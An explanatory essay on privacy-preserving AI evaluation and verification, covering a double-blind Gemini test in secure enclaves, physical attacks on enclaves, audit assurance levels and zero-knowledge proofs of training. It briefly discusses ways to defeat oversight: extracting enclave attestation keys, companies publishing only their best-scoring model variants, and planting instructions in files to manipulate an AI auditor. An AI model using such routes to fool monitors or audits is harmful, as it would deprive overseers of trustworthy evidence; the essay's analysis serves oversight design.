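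Google did not meet this standard in the trial. Running Gemini entirely on functions from open-source libraries would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's own code remained that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against a list. AVERI knew and accepted this. The program serving the model used Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without a network. This makes a leak less likely but does not prove that the hidden code had no other way to send data out.

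The privacy of AVERI's prompts depended partly on whether code that only Google could read handled them properly. Isaac and colleagues therefore overstated the protection of these prompts when they wrote in Google's announcement that "we can cryptographically verify" that both the evaluation data and the model remain private.

### How much depended on Google

The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider could break their guarantees only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. This is more reassuring when the cloud provider has no interest in the secrets, as with Microsoft in the GPT-2 trial, than when it is also the company under test, as in the Gemini trial.

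Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The enclave's operating system is open source, Google publishes the expected fingerprints, and an outside party has validated the build process. But outsiders cannot reproduce an individual build, because each one takes private signing keys as input, so AVERI could check that the fingerprints matched the published ones but could not derive them independently.

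Google also had physical control of the machines. *Double Blind Evals* states that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, but research from 2025 makes this doubtful. Several university teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD enclaves. One team extracted attestation keys (an attack named TEE.fail), which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine enclave. The team showed that this also undermined NVIDIA's protections for graphics processors. Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to withstand physical attacks. That is reasonable if the computers are in a guarded data centre and the threat is a thief, but it doesn't help an evaluator who needs to protect secrets from the data centre's owner.

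The trial therefore protected Google better than AVERI. Google's weights stayed in its own cloud, while AVERI had to rely on Google for the hidden code, the attestation and the hardware. AVERI was still much better protected than it would have been with an ordinary API, because the enclave makes an accidental leak through routine logging very unlikely. Someone at Google would have had to cheat deliberately to get the prompts. This seems good enough for prompts that MLCommons can replace. A government with classified questions about biological weapons should probably insist on using a machine that the developer doesn't control and on doing its own check of the attestation.

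### Whether the test is any good

Users who hear that a model passed a double-blind test will want to know whether it is the model they are using. Software fingerprints can't confirm this, because the weights are loaded separately. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system in which an enclave runs the audit and users can later verify that they are talking to the model that passed. The prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download, so no company had to trust the system with a secret model. In the Gemini trial a company did, but the attestation covered only the test. Zero-knowledge proofs could also connect a test to a product, but they would require much more computation. A partial check that needs little computation would be to send the same harmless prompts to the enclave and the public service and compare the replies.

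A perfectly secret, correctly run test of the right model may still not measure what people care about. If a model gives no harmful replies to 100 secret prompts drawn at random from dangerous requests, its true rate of harmful replies could still be about 3%, because the usual 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts. People who want a harmful reply also choose their prompts deliberately. If each rewording of a request had an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tried 200 of them would have an 87% chance of success. A test that sends each request once would miss most of this danger, however well the enclave worked.

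Companies can also choose which results to show. Trask and colleagues mention a laboratory that tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and then published the top scorer. MINT identifies the laboratory as Meta. A company can do this without seeing the questions in advance. It could run many versions through double-blind tests, announce the best result and keep the rest confidential, unless its agreement lets the evaluator disclose the number of versions tested.

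Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how outside evaluators can produce useful results now that leading AI companies have promised them access. Part of the answer is to give enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results, as ISED, a Canadian government department, advises in *What information should AI evaluators share?* That guidance belongs to a series by a network of government bodies that includes Singapore's institute. The Gemini trial published its method and none of its findings. This is defensible for a first test of the setup, but the public learned nothing about how safely Gemini behaves.

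Secret questions are also harder to criticise. Researchers can find ambiguous or badly chosen questions in a public benchmark and ask for corrections. Even within MLCommons, the working groups that wrote the AILuminate hazard criteria did not generally see the prompts, so a bad prompt could survive for a long time. MLCommons designed its reserve so that it can replace prompts periodically. If it published each set after retiring it, outsiders could at least judge whether the old scores were meaningful.

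## What AI governance has taken from the framework

The 2020 paper dealt with sensitive data in general. Three years later, Bluemke and colleagues examined how its five parts could apply to AI. They started from the premise that an outsider studying a model rarely needs all of it. They borrowed a way of sorting what a developer could release into the model itself, material for judging its risks (such as the developer's own test results), and material for rebuilding it (such as the training code). Someone testing a model for bias needs to query it but doesn't need the training code, so the developer can keep the code private.

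They described five uses.

| Use | What someone wants to find out | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Whether a model is biased or dangerous | The weights |
| Checking a deployed model | Whether it is the model that passed an audit | The weights |
| Monitoring private use | Whether a therapy app's model keeps to its guidelines | The users' conversations |
| Collective governance | Whether a jointly owned model is serving its agreed purpose | Each owner's data |
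| Markets for regulation | Whether a model meets a standard for one use, such as teaching children | The model, which stays on its owner's computers |

Collective governance is the least familiar of these. Several hospitals with data that a developer wants for training could refuse to let the developer use it unless the developer shares what it knows about accidents. This threat works only while the hospitals keep the data on their own computers, because a developer with a copy no longer needs them. Such a group could also collect reports of accidents. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely in 2023, people posted many screenshots on Twitter, and some turned out to be doctored. Bluemke and colleagues wanted a system in which a company's employee could report an incident anonymously and still prove that they worked there.

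### The case for one system

Bluemke and colleagues argued that people should design these uses together. An audit helps a school only if the school's software can look up the result and check that it applies to the model the school is using. The tool that tests the model, the register that stores the result and the product that relies on it therefore have to work together. The internet does this with open standards that nobody owns. In 2023, start-ups were already selling software for AI audits, and the researchers warned of closed systems that could not exchange results, or of one company owning the whole network. They urged people to act before the standards settled.

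The Gemini trial bears out part of this warning, since it was not connected to the earlier prototype that lets users check whether they are talking to the audited model.

Early standards can also lock in weak tools. A standard written in 2023 that required zero-knowledge proofs would have been useless for large models until late 2026. A sensible compromise would be an early standard that specifies what an audit record must contain, such as the model's fingerprint, the test and the tester, but leaves the choice of proof open.

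### Research agendas and funding

By 2024, the idea had reached the people who set research priorities, though mostly not under the name "structured transparency". Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, a call for work on AI governance from a major funder, listed "privacy-preserving transparency mechanisms" as an example of technical AI governance, alongside model evaluations and security for model weights. The call mentions neither structured transparency nor the 2020 paper, so although the funder cared about the same problem, it may not have got the idea from the framework.

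The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, received so many applications that it raised its bar for proposals in October 2024. It closed the call on 25 January 2026. According to its *Request for Proposals*, staff will spend more of their time looking for neglected problems themselves. Coefficient Giving still expected to give more to AI governance overall in 2026, and it may open new calls.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a research agenda, discusses the subject in more detail. It cites OpenMined's 2023 guide to auditing someone else's model, but not the 2020 paper. It considers whether secure enclaves and similar tools could give auditors nearly full access to a model. A good system would be easy for the developer to set up and would not weaken the developer's security. It would also leak nothing about the model to the auditor or about the audit to the developer.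 The agenda reports early work on such systems but no established practice.

It also sketches how users could check that the model answering them is the one that was audited. An auditor examines a model inside a group of enclaves, which then issue a certificate for a public register. Each later reply also comes with a certificate, and if it doesn't match the one in the register, the user is warned that the model has changed. But developers update their models more often than anyone audits them, so legitimate updates would set off the warning constantly. Every reply would also have to come from an enclave, and ordinary users would need a simple signal, like a browser's warning about an insecure website.

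In March 2026, five months before Google announced its trial, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the test must stay confidential. NIST, the center's parent agency, says the results will inform voluntary standards. The only application it names is measuring effects such as productivity gains. The agreement gives OpenMined's methods official attention, but it doesn't oblige any company to use them.

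### The right to ask

Better tools make it easier for a developer to accept an outside test, but the developer can still refuse. Beers and Toner pointed out that in every deployment of OpenMined's software up to then, the model's owner could reject any question. They argued that legislation should require companies to give access. They cited a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects and social media companies would have to give the approved researchers internal information. They also wanted legal protection for auditors, because companies can otherwise sue them or lock them out of their accounts.

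Under the proposed law, the company would no longer decide which questions deserve an answer, a power it could use to avoid embarrassing ones. In the framework's terms, this is flow governance by statute. PETs would still be useful, because a company that must answer a question has a stronger claim to protection for information the question doesn't cover.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and it lets the European Commission demand access to run its own evaluations. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice, published in 2025, also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. Because signing is voluntary and the developer chooses the evaluator, outside researchers still cannot make a developer answer questions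 it would rather avoid.

Those with a right to ask can also abuse it. Trask and colleagues warn that the tools are "morally agnostic", and this applies to governments as much as to companies. A ministry could use the same software to search private conversations for dissent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* raises a similar concern about checks built into AI chips, which could give a regulator sweeping control over other people's computing. It suggests designs in which the chip's owner volunteers evidence and nobody can monitor the chip remotely.

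### What auditors need besides a test

The most detailed plan for outside checks comes from AVERI, the institute that later tested Gemini. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four levels of assurance, with rough estimates of cost and readiness as of January 2026.

| Level | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
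| 1 | The model through an API, with safety filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Anything the company deliberately hides | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, past incidents, staff in many departments | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Tampered monitoring, collusion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
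| 4 | All of this, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by several teams | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels depended on large investments being made soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

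A double-blind test like Gemini's fits into the first level, where auditors run private questions through an API. It would also be useful at higher levels, because Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company cannot monitor. But much of what their auditors need would come from sources like meeting notes and interviews, which could show whether managers overruled a safety team. For this material, the plan relies on older methods. Auditors would either read files at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement or divide the work so that none of them sees everything.

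The plan also includes an "auditor of auditors" that could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's credentials. It is modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Structured transparency is meant to avoid this extra layer of overseers, but it seems necessary here because an enclave can't be used to judge whether an interviewer asked good questions. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to stop paying their auditors directly, since an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

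One proposal for dealing with refusals borrows a rule from financial auditing. If a company withholds access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference. Governments could also require an audit before they buy an AI system. Both measures put pressure on companies without giving auditors a new right of access, though the first works only once a company has agreed to an audit.

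An auditor with ordinary confidential access can learn a good deal, but the public may see little of it. Suppose a developer lets an auditor study internal data on how fast its models are improving, then removes the most informative evidence from the published report because it could help other developers. The reason may be sound, but readers would have to take the auditor's word for the conclusion. This is the bundling problem again, because the evidence that would convince the public might also help a competitor. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the auditor had calculated a figure correctly from hidden numbers, but not that the auditor had chosen the right numbers.

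Proofs also have a theoretical limit when a result depends on something outside the computer, such as a laboratory experiment, a web page or a person's judgement. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) showed in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no zero-knowledge method can cover all such computations, even if both sides can spend far longer on the proof than the computation took. They propose that the outside source sign each answer. The proof can then show that the computation used signed answers without revealing them, and it can be efficient for both sides. For a medical assessment, the clinic would sign the patient's test results, but people would still have to decide whether to believe the clinic.

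### Agreements between rival states

No court can compel rival states to answer, and neither side is likely to trust the other's auditors. Drexler hoped that structured transparency would let such states show each other that their weapons were defensive. Researchers have since applied the same idea to AI itself. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule that states must evaluate powerful models for risks to international security before deploying them widely. Each state would want proof that the other was complying, but would not want to give away its own models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify many such agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some of them with existing hardware.

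One proposal closely resembles the sniffer dog. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an AI system could read a state's secret files and report only a harmless conclusion, such as whether a model had passed its evaluation. This could extend private checking to work that no simple program can do, including some of the reading that human auditors do now. The paper estimates that developing such a system would take one to four years. It also warns that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy, and that the models would need better defences against manipulation. Manipulation seems especially hard to prevent, because the state under inspection supplies the files and could plant instructions in them.

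Researchers disagree about how much such checks should depend on chips. Security features in AI chips could sign a record of what each chip did, much as an enclave attests to its software. But a few companies design these chips, and a state would have to trust that its rival had not persuaded one of them to leave a back door. A state also has physical control of its own data centres, and researchers with physical access have already broken enclaves. New chips designed for verification might resist such attacks better, but by one 2026 estimate they could take six to ten years to develop and install.

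*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes monitoring the cables between computers. Network taps record the traffic, and the operator commits to the records. Inspectors choose random samples, and computers with no outside connection repeat that part of the work to check whether the results match. The plan separates these powerful computers from a few very simple devices that take fingerprints, compare results and control what information leaves. Only the simple devices have to be secure, and two states that distrust each other could examine them far more easily than an advanced AI chip. Zero-knowledge proofs are the backup, in case they mature and become the better choice.

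### Proving how a model was trained

A zero-knowledge proof would spare a developer from bringing its weights and data to a shared checking site. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to do this for an entire training run:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a fingerprint that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the model's starting weights.
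2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the procedure. It could not have prepared for these items, because it committed to the dataset before the auditor chose.
3. During training, the developer's processors fingerprint selected intermediate results at every step, while network taps fingerprint the messages between machines.
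4. The auditor picks a step and some random numbers from its results. The developer repeats the step from saved weights and proves that those numbers match the fingerprints and follow from the procedure.

The proof can also carry a running total of the computing used, and fail if the total passes an agreed limit. This would be valuable because the EU applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, and regulators currently rely on developers to report the figure.

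Random sampling reduces the amount of checking needed. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks all miss them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. But if only one number in 10,000 is wrong, the same checks miss it 63% of the time. Sampling is therefore good enough to catch a developer who trains a different model from the one declared, but perhaps not one who makes a small, well-chosen alteration.

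Baker and colleagues had estimated that existing zero-knowledge methods would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the developer's extra cost at 2 to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the lower one covers preparing to be checked but not the proofs themselves. Their estimates of the workload and hardware speed imply that proving one full training step, even with sampling, would occupy 1,024 processors for about seven hours. They expect a mixture of mostly smaller checks to cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget.

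Most of the 2 to 10% comes from making the training repeatable. Processors normally add numbers in whatever order they become ready, and the rounding differs each time, so a repeated step would not match its fingerprints. The researchers base their estimate for forcing a fixed order on a model with 7 billion parameters on eight processors, and apply it to one with 405 billion. Large runs often split each layer across several processors, and a fixed order there cuts communication speed by 64 to 89%. Avoiding this would take new software, which the paper proposes but does not test.

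Other parts of the plan are also unbuilt. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof, in the arithmetic that processors actually use, of the training stage that calculates changes to a large language model's weights. The paper calls this its riskiest milestone and says that failure would mean redesigning the protocol. It lists 13 open problems and estimates about 36 months to a proof of concept, which would be mid-2029. That makes AVERI's hope of reaching the highest level of assurance by late 2027 look optimistic.

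The design also covers only the first and largest phase of training, in a single data centre, for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many leading models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and developers increasingly improve them afterwards with reinforcement learning, which trains a model using its scores on practice tasks. The paper leaves both as later extensions. Its title claims that verification "is possible", but the design, though credible, is untested in its hardest parts.

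A proof that covers less could require less computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a proof that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The computation it requires does not increase with the length of training. Such a proof would be enough for a buyer who cares only about performance, but a treaty that limits computing power would still need a record of the training.

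Even a perfect proof about a declared training run cannot rule out a secret one elsewhere. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols to show that a data centre is not training a frontier model. The protocols rely on the fact that a data centre can divide the work of answering customers' questions into separate compartments, but not the work of training a frontier model. Inspectors could therefore check for the separation without learning what the computers were doing, though they would still need to know where the data centres are.
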